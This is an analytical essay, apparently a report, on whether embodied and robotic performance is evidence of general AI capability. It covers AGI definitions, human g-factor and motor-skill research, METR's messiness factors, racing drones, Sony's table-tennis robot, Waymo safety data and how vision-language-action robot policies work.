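If a hundred pocket calculators differed only in how many digits they could handle, their scores on adding, multiplying and dividing longer and longer numbers would correlate almost perfectly. One factor would explain nearly all the variance, even though the calculators could do only arithmetic. A skill can also be one of the many things people can do yet have no g loading. If everyone folded towels equally well, towel-folding scores would not vary, so they could not correlate with anything.

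Even in people, the way abilities vary together across individuals is a poor guide to how they vary together within one individual. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports on 101 young adults who did nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions over six months. The g factor was much less prominent in the changes in one person's scores over time than in the differences between people.

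This is why g cannot replace the previous section's measure of generality, which describes a single system. To measure a robot's breadth, evaluators have to choose a set of tasks and test it on each one.

### Four proposals for AI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities from CHC theory, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two totals.

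The proposal avoids confusing g with breadth, because it uses CHC only as a list of abilities to test and then adds up one system's scores. But the list comes from research on how people differ, and such research could easily miss an ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skill and touch because they want to test what a mind can do, not how good its motors and sensors are. This is partly reasonable, since a person who loses the use of both hands does not become less intelligent. But folding a sheet takes control as well as good motors. If a robot drops the sheet because its policy closed the gripper too late, the failure is in control rather than hardware. The test itself does not exclude motor skill entirely, since its speed score includes reaction time and moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse.

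Adding motor skill as an eleventh ability of equal weight, on which a chatbot would score zero, would lower GPT-5's score only from 57% to about 52%. More importantly, a system with no motor skill could score at most 91%, so it could not qualify as AGI.

Google DeepMind's framework gives physical abilities a small place. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Motor control belongs to generation, along with writing, speech and operating a computer. They treat generation as the ability to carry out an action, which they consider at least partly separable from the ability to choose one. They mention that touch could be useful for cooking or manufacturing,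 but do not cover it in detail because its importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear.

A system's result would be a profile showing what percentage of a sample of adults the system outperforms on each faculty. Falling below the median person on any faculty would reveal a significant weakness. Whether a model that cannot move falls below the median on generation depends on how testers combine the scores within that faculty, and Burnell and colleagues leave the method open. With a simple average, excellent writing could offset a complete lack of motor control. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, so no system has a score yet. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation, which did not include generation.

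In *Levels of AGI*, an earlier DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rank AI systems by performance and generality. A "competent" AGI, for example, would perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They write that the ability to perform physical tasks adds to a system's generality but that AGI does not require it. They allow that a system might need a body to acquire some knowledge of the world, in which case having one would matter as a route to AGI.

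That seems a sensible compromise, but their ranking doesn't reflect it. The column for general systems covers only "non-physical tasks", so a language model that learned to make beds would stay in the same place. The position also leaves open how much generality a physical task adds, which someone would need to know to compare a robot with a language model.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers physical skill most extensively. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, have nine scales, including one for manipulating objects and one for robotic intelligence, meaning the ability to act autonomously in real surroundings. Each scale has five levels, ordered by how hard the tasks are for AI. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* presents reaching level 5 on every scale, which a system without a body could never do,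 as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence.

The OECD rated the state of the art in November 2024 at level 3 for language and level 2 on both robotic scales. Typical manipulation tasks include moving toy blocks into a container at level 2, setting a table at level 3, unloading a dishwasher at level 4 and helping someone get dressed at level 5. These ratings are old for a fast-moving field, and the OECD planned a first update for early 2026. They also depend partly on expert judgement, because the review found no benchmark that comprehensively covers manipulation at the top two levels.

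The indicators also rate the whole field, not individual systems. If one machine reached level 5 in language and another reached it in manipulation, both scales would show level 5. Nine narrow machines could each top one of the nine scales, and the benchmark would appear to have been met even though no general system existed. Judging generality would require applying the indicators to one system at a time.

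Including robots makes sense because the OECD wants its indicators to help governments anticipate AI's effects on work and education, and many jobs involve manual work. A later OECD paper (2026) maps the indicators to occupations and finds that the kind of AI that matters most differs between them. For some it is systems that handle language and reasoning, and for others it is robots and machine vision. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, say they are not trying to predict automation.

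### Did the definitions move when robots proved hard?

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

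Some of the history is consistent with the idea that physical tasks were left out because machines do badly at them. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Morris and colleagues remark that physical abilities seem to lag behind others in the same paragraph where they argue against requiring them. Poor performance would be a bad reason to leave out physical tasks, just as it would be a bad reason for a school to drop geometry from its exams.

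The objection is weaker against Hendrycks and colleagues, who adopted a distinction between mental and motor ability that psychologists had drawn for their own reasons. Even if disappointment with robots did shape the definitions, excluding motor skill could still be right. That depends largely on how separate the two abilities are in people. If motor skill were closely tied to g, leaving it out would look arbitrary.

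### Motor skill and g in people

Psychomotor tests demand both quick perception and controlled movement. Until the 1990s, most psychologists thought the abilities behind them were independent of cognitive ability. In *Correlation of General Cognitive Ability and Psychomotor Tracking Tests*, Ree and Carretta (1995) checked this by giving 354 United States Air Force recruits four written tests of verbal and mathematical ability and three computer tests with joysticks. In one joystick test, a cross and a bar drifted at random, and the recruit had to keep both centered, using one hand for each.

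Scores on the written tests and the joystick tests had an average correlation of only about 0.13. But the Air Force had already selected these recruits partly by their written scores, so their scores varied less than the wider population's, which lowers correlations. After a standard correction for this, the average rose to 0.26. The average g loading was 0.82 for the written tests and 0.34 for the joystick scores, so g explained about 67% of the variance in written scores and 12% in joystick scores. The joystick score with the highest loading, 0.51, was the time recruits took to cancel digits that appeared while they were tracking a target.

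These correlations can be turned into likelihood ratios. If scores follow the usual bell curve and two tests correlate at r, the chance that someone above average on one is also above average on the other is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.26, 58% of people who are above average on a written test are also above average on the joystick test, compared with 42% of people who are below average on the written test. An above-average joystick score is therefore about 1.4 times as likely from someone in the first group as from someone in the second. The four written tests have an average corrected correlation of 0.72 with one another, which gives a ratio of about 3.1. Skill with a joystick is some evidence of cognitive ability, but considerably weaker evidence than another written test.

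Chaiken, Kyllonen and Tirre (1999), in *Organization and Components of Psychomotor Ability*, found a much closer relationship. They gave 161 young adults a wide range of cognitive tests and computer tests that used joysticks and pedals. The path from g to a general psychomotor factor was between 0.67 and 0.69 in their main analyses, so g explained a little under half of that factor's variance. Ree and Carretta's 0.34 is lower partly because it is an average for single scores, which include measurement errors and quirks of each test that a factor drawn from many tests mostly leaves out.

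Chaiken and colleagues' explanation for the link matters more for AI than the link's exact size. They think working memory, the ability to hold and use several pieces of information at once, limits performance on unfamiliar and complicated motor tasks. For example, a person moving two sticks according to two different rules has to keep both rules in mind. The link persisted with some practice. Over seven repetitions of four of the tests, the coefficient for g stayed between 0.63 and 0.77, while the one for mental processing speed rose from 0.10 to 0.41. Still, seven repetitions of eight to ten minutes are far less practice than a professional pianist gets. The study's definition of a psychomotor task also gave no special weight to dexterity, strength or steadiness, which making a bed requires.

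Results from children are mixed. *Task-Specific and Latent Relationships Between Motor Skills and Executive Functions* found a statistically insignificant correlation of 0.26 between preschoolers' general motor skill and their performance on tests of executive function. *The association between motor coordination, behavior, cognition and brain structure in children* found that children whose parents reported poor coordination did worse on tests of fluid cognition but not crystallised cognition. Researchers still disagree about whether psychomotor ability is a cognitive ability, according to *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment*.

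In people, motor skill is probably related to g, at least for new and complex tasks, contrary to the old view. That lends some support to including motor skill in a measure of general ability. But ordinary cognitive tests are much better indicators of g, so the relationship doesn't support treating motor skill as the best evidence of general ability.

### One large factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers have run similar analyses on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. They usually find one large factor. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), gave 12 tests to 591 models and found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests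 creativity in six domains, reports 81.5% for 83 models. Krakauer found that the first principal component explained 90% of the variance for 19 models and five benchmarks.

The number of factors is less settled. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) identified three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but that up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

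These percentages are higher than the 40% to 60% typical of people, but the calculators show why this doesn't mean that language models have more general intelligence than people do. Krakauer gives several reasons why the scores of AI models would rise and fall together. Companies design each model to improve on earlier ones, so in a sample that spans several years, the newer models score higher on everything. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies tune them for well-known benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) accordingly describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive.

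Progress over time is probably not the whole explanation. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component in Krakauer's data still explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks. It explained only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to train models to reason at length. Krakauer takes this as a sign of growing specialisation. That may be right, but the later group has only four models. With four models, at most three components can explain any variance, so the largest must explain at least a third even if the scores are unrelated.

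Krakauer's five main benchmarks cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and science. A strong common factor among them is decent evidence that a model that is good at one will be good at the others. It can't show whether the model would be good at folding towels, because none of the benchmarks involves movement.

### Why the human correlation may not carry over to AI

People with good scores on joystick tests tend to have somewhat higher g, but the same may not be true of machines. If Chaiken and colleagues are right, the correlation exists because a person facing an unfamiliar motor task has to rely on working memory, which reasoning also uses. A machine's motor control and reasoning may not share a limit like this. For example, the Air Force recruits had to hold a drifting cross in place. A short program could probably do this very well by measuring how far the cross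 has moved and pushing it back in proportion, without being able to read a paragraph or solve an equation.

People also share a history that AI systems lack. Nearly everyone learned to move and talk in childhood, using a brain with the same basic design, so whatever helps or harms a person's brain can affect both abilities. Developers can give an AI system either ability without the other. For example, they can train a robot policy on recordings of bed-making without teaching it arithmetic, or train a language model that has never controlled a limb.

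Any correlation in AI would also depend heavily on which systems were in the sample. Suppose researchers tested fifty chatbots and fifty bed-making robots on both text and motor tasks. Each group would fail the other's tasks, so text and motor scores would have a strong negative correlation. Suppose instead they tested fifty general-purpose models of increasing size, all connected to the same robot. The larger models might do better at both, which would make the correlation positive, but this is uncertain because language models have had uneven results on robots so far. Human samples vary too, but they can't be split into groups built for entirely different tasks.

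A more direct test would be to train a single system on motor tasks and measure whether its other abilities improve. This would measure transfer within the system, without assuming that a pattern found among people or chatbots also holds for robots.

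## What messy and hostile environments demand, and how narrow systems meet the demand

People who are impressed by robots usually reason that homes and streets are full of surprises, and that a narrow system couldn't cope with them. Checking this requires a way to judge how messy an environment is, and evidence of how narrow systems perform in messy ones.

### Grading an environment

Five questions cover most of what makes an environment messy or adversarial:

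- Can the system observe everything relevant? A chess program has the whole board, but a driver can't see a child behind a parked van.
- Does the environment change while the system does nothing? Traffic does and a spreadsheet doesn't. (A few newer tests of language models keep the world moving while the model thinks.)
- Can the system undo its mistakes?
- Did the designers know the rules in advance, including how things respond to the system's actions?
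- Are there opponents who adapt to make the system fail?

| Environment | All visible? | Changes by itself? | Mistakes reversible? | Rules known? | Opponents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of chess | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Factory welding cell | Nearly | Only on schedule | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Open web | No | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | Sometimes |
| Security contest | No | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | Yes |
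| City street | No | Yes | Often not | Partly | Rarely |
| Drone race | No | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Table tennis match | Nearly | Yes | No, but each costs one point | Yes | Yes |

The grades are rough, but they show that an environment can rate high on one property and low on others. Chess has determined opponents but is otherwise tidy. Table tennis is extremely fast, but a match has one ball, one table and a short rulebook.

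None of the five questions mentions a body, so having a body and facing a mess can vary separately:

| | Tidy | Messy |
|---|---|---|
| **No body** | A written exam | The open web; a contest in which teams break into each other's computers while defending their own |
| **Body** | A robot welder in a factory cell | A taxi in city traffic |

A factory welding robot can repeat the same movements all day because engineers have fixed every part in place and fenced people out. A software agent shopping on the open web has no body, but pages can change while it is using them, some purchases are final, and some sites contain text meant to mislead it.

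Arguments about robots often compare opposite corners of this second table, such as the bed-maker in a messy physical place and the question-answerer on a tidy exam. If the bed-maker seems more impressive, the reason could be its body, the mess or both. Comparing a household robot with an agent on the open web would better isolate what the body adds.

### Messiness in software tasks

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models complete long tasks, has tried to measure the messiness of software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) scored about a hundred tasks by counting how many of 16 "messiness factors" each one had.

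Several factors match the questions above. A task gets a point if the agent has to find out things it could not have known beforehand, if the environment changes even when the agent does nothing, or if other programs exploit the agent's weaknesses. It also gets a point if a fairly weak human professional would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake that does lasting harm in the first half of the work. Other factors concern the goal, such as whether the instructions leave the scoring unclear and whether the agent can easily check its answer. A taxi ride across a city would plausibly get at least five points, because the surroundings change, mistakes can be irreversible, the driver has to seek information and coordinate with others in real time, and starting again is difficult.

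METR's tasks were fairly tidy. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues think writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Longer tasks are harder for models, but models did worse on messier software tasks than the time those tasks take people would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by roughly 8.1%, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. Yet on tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messier and tidier tasks. There was no sign that messiness created a barrier that general improvement in language models could not overcome.

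Kwa and colleagues chose the factors partly because they seemed likely to trouble the models of the time, so the factors may exaggerate the effect. A small experiment also gives some reason to doubt that mess affects people and models in the same way. The researchers took a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the mention of which report to look in. People's average time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 improved from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. The vaguer question made it search more widely.

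More recent work qualifies these findings but does not overturn them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work and reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's newer set of 228 tasks. It finds that the time a task takes people is a good guide overall to its difficulty for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The kink matters for studying messiness because the effect of messiness is the difficulty that remains after accounting for task length.

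METR's list also has no factor for how closely a task resembles the model's training data. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* includes this among the roughly 25 factors on which it grades the same tasks. For narrow systems, this resemblance could matter more than all the other factors, because a very messy environment can still be very familiar to the system.

### Why mess might call for generality

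The best argument that success in messy environments is evidence of general capability starts with the number of possible situations. Suppose a street scene could vary in only 20 yes-or-no ways, such as whether it is raining, whether the traffic light works and whether someone is standing in the road. That allows 2²⁰ combinations, or over a million, and real streets vary in many more ways. Engineers can't write a response to each combination, and no set of recordings will contain them all. A system that copes must have some way to handle cases nobody foresaw.

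Broad understanding would let a system handle surprises. A driver who has never seen a sofa fall off a lorry still knows that sofas are heavy, that this one will keep sliding for a while, and that the car alongside may swerve. The driver learned these things mostly outside a car, from experience with furniture, friction and other people. Since nobody can predict what knowledge the next surprise will require, a system that handles surprises well probably knows a lot about many things.

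According to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in *Naturalism and teleology* (1996), the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with complexity in its environment. He calls this the environmental complexity thesis. An organism whose surroundings never varied could do the same thing all its life, while one whose food and enemies come and go benefits from sensing them and adjusting.

In *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, Lyon finds support for the thesis in bacteria. Microbiologists already treat the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are, though Lyon warns that this number does not always reliably indicate how complex the bacterium's behaviour is.

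The environmental complexity thesis is about what cognition is for, and it does not imply that every organism in a complex environment understands that environment broadly. Bacteria suggest that some do not. Extra signalling proteins let a bacterium detect and respond to more things, but this is closer to a longer list of specialised reactions than to general intelligence. Seth's *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* distinguishes complex behaviour from complex mechanisms. Brooks's robots Tom and Jerry, for example, behaved in a fairly lifelike way using a very simple mechanism.

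*Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths) contrasts the thesis with a rival account, signal detection theory, in which cognition helps by using built-in biases to exploit regularities in the environment.

A short rule can cover an unlimited number of situations if they have something in common, which weakens the argument from surprises. "Brake for anything solid in the lane" works for a sofa, a deer or a fallen tree, with no need to identify any of them. So even if nobody can list the situations, that doesn't show that coping with them takes broad understanding. Whether it does depends on how much they have in common, and studying specialists is the best way to find out.

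### Insects and evolved reflexes

A moth hunted by a bat is in an extremely hostile environment. It is dark, the bat is faster, and one mistake can be fatal. Moths in the family Noctuidae have only two sensory cells in each ear for detecting the bat's ultrasonic calls. The moth turns and flies away from faint calls. When the calls are loud because the bat is close, it loops erratically or dives toward the ground.

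This reflex works against many bats, even in places the moth has never visited, and it requires no idea of what a bat is. The hard part was developing the reflex, which took millions of years. Bats ate the moths with worse responses, and the survivors passed on a reflex that fits what nearly all such attacks have in common.

A system that relies on a regularity can fail when that regularity breaks. Many flying insects stay upright by turning their backs toward the brightest part of their surroundings, which at night was the sky until people installed lamps. Near a lamp, the same reflex probably makes them tilt and circle it. An insect that understood light more broadly could work out what had gone wrong. Insects do learn some things (honeybees remember the places and colours of good flowers), but the moth's escape doesn't depend on learning.

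### Racing drones

In drone racing, pilots wear headsets that show the view from their drones' cameras, and fly them through a series of gates at over 100 km/h. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone called Swift that raced three human champions on a track with seven gates. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and set the fastest time.

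During a race, Swift repeats four steps:

1. It estimates its own movement from its camera and motion sensors.
2. A neural network finds the corners of any gate in the camera image.
3. Software compares those corners with a map of the track to correct the estimate of where the drone is.
4. A small second network, the policy, turns the corrected estimate into commands for thrust and rotation.

The policy learned in simulation, where crashes do no damage. It was rewarded for getting closer to the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. The team then flew the drone around the real track while external cameras recorded its exact position. They used these recordings to measure the errors in the simulator and in Swift's sensing, added those errors to the simulation, and trained the policy further.

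Nearly everything that makes a race messy had therefore been dealt with before the start. The map made up for a camera that sees only part of the track, and simulation let Swift learn from mistakes that would be irreversible in a real race. Swift also reacted much faster, with a delay of 40 milliseconds between sensing and acting, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, although the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often.

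Swift had no information about the opposing drone, so it flew the same way whether it was ahead or behind, while human pilots could slow down to protect a lead. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the opponent. The human pilots could also carry on after a crash if the drone still worked, and could adjust to a change in lighting. Swift had no training in recovering from crashes, and its perception could fail if the track looked different from how it had looked in training. The human pilots were clearly better at handling surprises like these, which are the kind that the argument for generality is about.

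Later drones needed less special preparation. *On Your Own* (2025) describes one that beat professional pilots in an arena with equipment for measuring its exact position, and was competitive with a champion in an arena without such equipment to help with tuning. At a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers supplied both the drones and the track. According to *MonoRace* (2026), the system of that name won the contest against human pilots there. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that the pilots it beat included three former world champions. 张 (2026) explains in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, a Chinese newspaper report, that the system uses a single forward-facing camera and a small network that sends 500 commands a second straight to the motors.

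MonoRace is an advance on Swift because its makers controlled less of the environment. But in a separate race with four autonomous drones flying at once, it came third because it had no way to avoid collisions, even though it was more than twice as fast as the slowest drone. Adding other drones was a small change to the task, and a pilot with even a modest general understanding of flying would have known to steer around them.

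### Table tennis

A table tennis robot faces an opponent who chooses every shot to make it miss. Google DeepMind built one that played matches against people of different skill levels, and *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) reports that players noticed it was weak against underspin. Beginners were less able to find such weaknesses.

Sony AI's robot, Ace, has gone much further. *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (Walia, 2026) reports that in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite amateurs but lost both of its matches against professionals. From February to April 2026, it played eight professionals with current or recent world rankings and won at least one match against seven of them, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). (Sony's hardware paper gives the figure as eight out of nine.) The players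 it beat included Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals. It did less well against men, losing every match against one of them and two thirds of its matches against another. More than half of the sessions were internal assessments without outside umpires.

Ace's success has several sources:

- **Sensing.** High-speed cameras track the ball, and AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) describes a further device that measures its spin. Ace detects the ball's position in about 8.5 milliseconds.
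- **Simulation.** The policy for rallies learned in simulation. Physical equations, with learned corrections, predict how the ball flies and how it bounces off the table and racket.
- **Data.** The simulated shots include ones recorded in Ace's earlier matches, so each strong opponent improved its training for the next.
- **Hardware.** Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, found no commercial robot fast enough, so they measured how good players move and built an arm to match. It can repeat a full swing every 0.8 seconds, with the racket reaching 22 metres per second.

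Ace is also hard to predict because it varies its shots during a match among nine combinations of aim (left, middle or right) and spin (backspin, topspin or neither). Hirano said that she would try to exploit a human opponent's discouragement or overconfidence, but that she couldn't do this against Ace because it simply reset after a mistake. Ace therefore won partly because it lacks human psychology.

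The matches offer little evidence of how well Ace would hold up if opponents had longer to study it. All eight professionals were new to it, so they had little chance to find ways to beat it, as ordinary players did with OpenAI Five within days of its release. Only one of them, Shiomi, played it on two dates. Ace won 75% of their matches on the first date and all of them on the second, three weeks later. This is weak evidence that Ace can hold up against a returning opponent, since it comes from a single player. Much of Ace's longer-term adaptation came from its engineers, who fitted stronger motors, enlarged the networks and retrained the policy between the 2025 and 2026 matches.

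More fundamentally, a specialist can handle such a hostile opponent because the opponent has few options. Whatever a player plans, Ace only has to deal with a ball that has some position, speed and spin, and engineers can cover most of that range in simulation. An attacker in a security contest, by contrast, may exploit a flaw in a program, a careless setting or a gullible employee. A system has no comparable range of attacks to practise on, so general knowledge should count for more there, even though the contest isn't physical.

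### Driverless taxis

City streets are a tougher test of the argument from surprises, because nobody can simulate everything that might happen on them. Waymo's taxis, which have no driver inside, completed about 1.53 million rides in California alone in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

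| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo made this comparison itself, but the method is reasonable. It leaves freeways out of the human figures and adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It also raises the human figure for crashes with any injury to account for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

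An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate was higher in only one of the four cities, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

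The cars rely on several kinds of help. They drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so a car starts each trip with the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights on record, and its software mainly has to detect what is different. Cameras, radar and laser sensors cover all directions at once. Software predicts where nearby people and vehicles will go and chooses a path that avoids them. When the car can't find a safe path, it can usually slow down or stop. It can also send a question to a staff member, who looks through its cameras and might answer that a lane is closed or suggest a way around an obstacle, but the car still does the steering and braking.

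The types of crash Waymo avoids suggest that its safety comes from constant attention. At Waymo's mileage, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end collisions, the figures are 169 and 88. This improvement is much smaller, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. Many human crashes at intersections happen because someone who understands streets well is tired, distracted or in a hurry. A system that always pays attention can therefore have a far better crash record than people while understanding much less than they do.

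Human drivers' rate of injury crashes also varies widely by city, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas. Whatever makes San Francisco harder for people seems to affect Waymo's cars far less, which fits METR's finding that scrambled file names slowed people down but not o1.

### Whether rare events on the road need general understanding

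Someone who sees success in messy environments as evidence of generality can accept all of this and reply that specialized systems can learn the common driving situations. The real test, they would say, is the rare ones, such as a flooded road, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a parade. Crash totals are weak evidence of how a system handles these, because they mostly reflect common situations. They are also weak evidence about deaths, because American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, or only about three in 271 million miles.

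Waymo's failures give this reply some support. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars correctly treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that staff were slow to answer. Stopped cars added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

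The cars already had the right rule for a dark traffic light, but their confidence was sometimes too low to apply it in unusual circumstances, so people supplied the missing judgement. This arrangement works well when unusual situations are rare and scattered, but badly when a single event creates them for hundreds of cars at once. A human driver in the same blackout could look around, realise that the power was out and expect the next signal to be dark too.

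Another failure is harder to interpret. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because cars in Austin and Atlanta had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. Stopped school buses are common and the rule about them is in every American driving handbook, so this looks more like an ordinary defect than a rare event that a narrow system couldn't handle. But Austin's school district reported more violations after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. Most people would need to be told the rule only once to apply it everywhere, and that ability is a large part of what people mean by general understanding.

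The defender is therefore partly right. Some situations on the road do call for broad understanding, and Waymo's staff currently supply some of it. The crash record reflects the cars, the maps and the staff together, just as a score on ARC-AGI-3 always reflected both a model and its harness. Measuring the staff's contribution would require knowing how often the cars request help per mile and what they would have done without an answer.

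Stopping also hides failures of understanding. A car that stops whenever it can't interpret a situation will seldom hurt anyone, but it will block junctions and delay passengers. A racing drone can't pause in front of a gate, and Ace can't take extra time to return a smash, but both operate in conditions known almost exactly in advance. Each of these specialists has some way of succeeding without understanding the unexpected. A robot in an unfamiliar home can often stop safely too, but it has no traffic law, painted lanes or detailed map to rely on, so preparation may explain less of its success.

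## What robot results in new homes, tasks and bodies show

Most of a household robot's preparation comes from its training, so to judge its success in a new home, we need to know how that training works and what it included.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Most general-purpose robot policies are VLAs. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one from the company Physical Intelligence. The team started with Gemma 3, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) with about 4 billion weights. This part of a VLA is called the backbone, and it has learned from the web what many things look like and what people call them.

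A backbone can help a robot apply skills learned from robot data to situations the data didn't cover. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of RT-2, an earlier VLA that could move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. RT-2 had learned from robot recordings how to move objects, and its backbone could recognise the singer.

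The recordings usually come from people operating robots remotely. Each one contains camera images, joint positions, the commands that moved the robot, and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". Training then adjusts the weights to maximise the average value of

log π(a | o, c)

where a is the recorded movement, o is what the cameras and joint sensors registered just before it, and c is the prompt. The policy learns to give a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did in that situation. (π0.7 uses an approximation to this formula.)

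VLAs differ in how they produce movements. The simplest, such as OpenVLA, use the language model's ordinary output. At each step, OpenVLA produces seven symbols, three to move the hand, three to turn it and one to control the gripper. Another model, π0-FAST, compresses a stretch of movement into a short string of symbols, which helps most when the movements are fast.

π0.7 instead has a second network, called the action expert, with 860 million weights. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in five steps until they form a plausible movement. This is useful because there is often more than one good way to do something. If half the demonstrators reach to the left of a vase and half reach to the right, a policy that averages them will knock the vase over. The action expert can pick one side.

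The action expert plans 50 commands at a time, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a new plan based on more recent images. In the main experiments, the commands were joint positions, and a simple controller turned them into motor effort. π0.7 is therefore mostly responsible for how the robot moves, unlike a model that only sends a trained controller instructions such as "pick up the pillow".

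The prompt for π0.7 can also specify how fast and how well to do the job. These labels let the company train on clumsy attempts and failures, because the model learns which recordings were bad and an operator can then ask for the best quality. Without them, adding lower-quality laundry recordings could make the policy worse. The prompt can also include pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image model with 14 billion weights generates these pictures, so some of the robot's performance depends on a model much larger than the policy.

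### A scale of novelty

In *π0.5*, its 2025 announcement of an earlier model, Physical Intelligence called generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics and said that it must occur at many levels. Stulp and colleagues use a definition of transfer that names three things that can change: the robot, the task and the environment. Dividing these further gives a rough scale:

| What is new | Example | What can stay the same |
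|---|---|---|
| Object positions | The towel is at the other end of the table | The towel, the room, the chore and the robot |
| Objects | The towel is larger and thicker | The room, the chore and the robot |
| Rooms | The bed is higher and there is little space to walk round it | The chore and the robot |
| Instructions | "Pick up the object I would use to eat soup" | The movements |
| Tasks | Loading an air fryer, with no robot recordings of anyone doing it | The separate movements, such as gripping and opening |
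| Bodies | Folding a shirt with longer, heavier arms | The chore |

The order is only approximate, because a small change low in the table can be easier than a large one near the top. For example, moving to a nearly identical arm may be easier than working in a very cramped bedroom.

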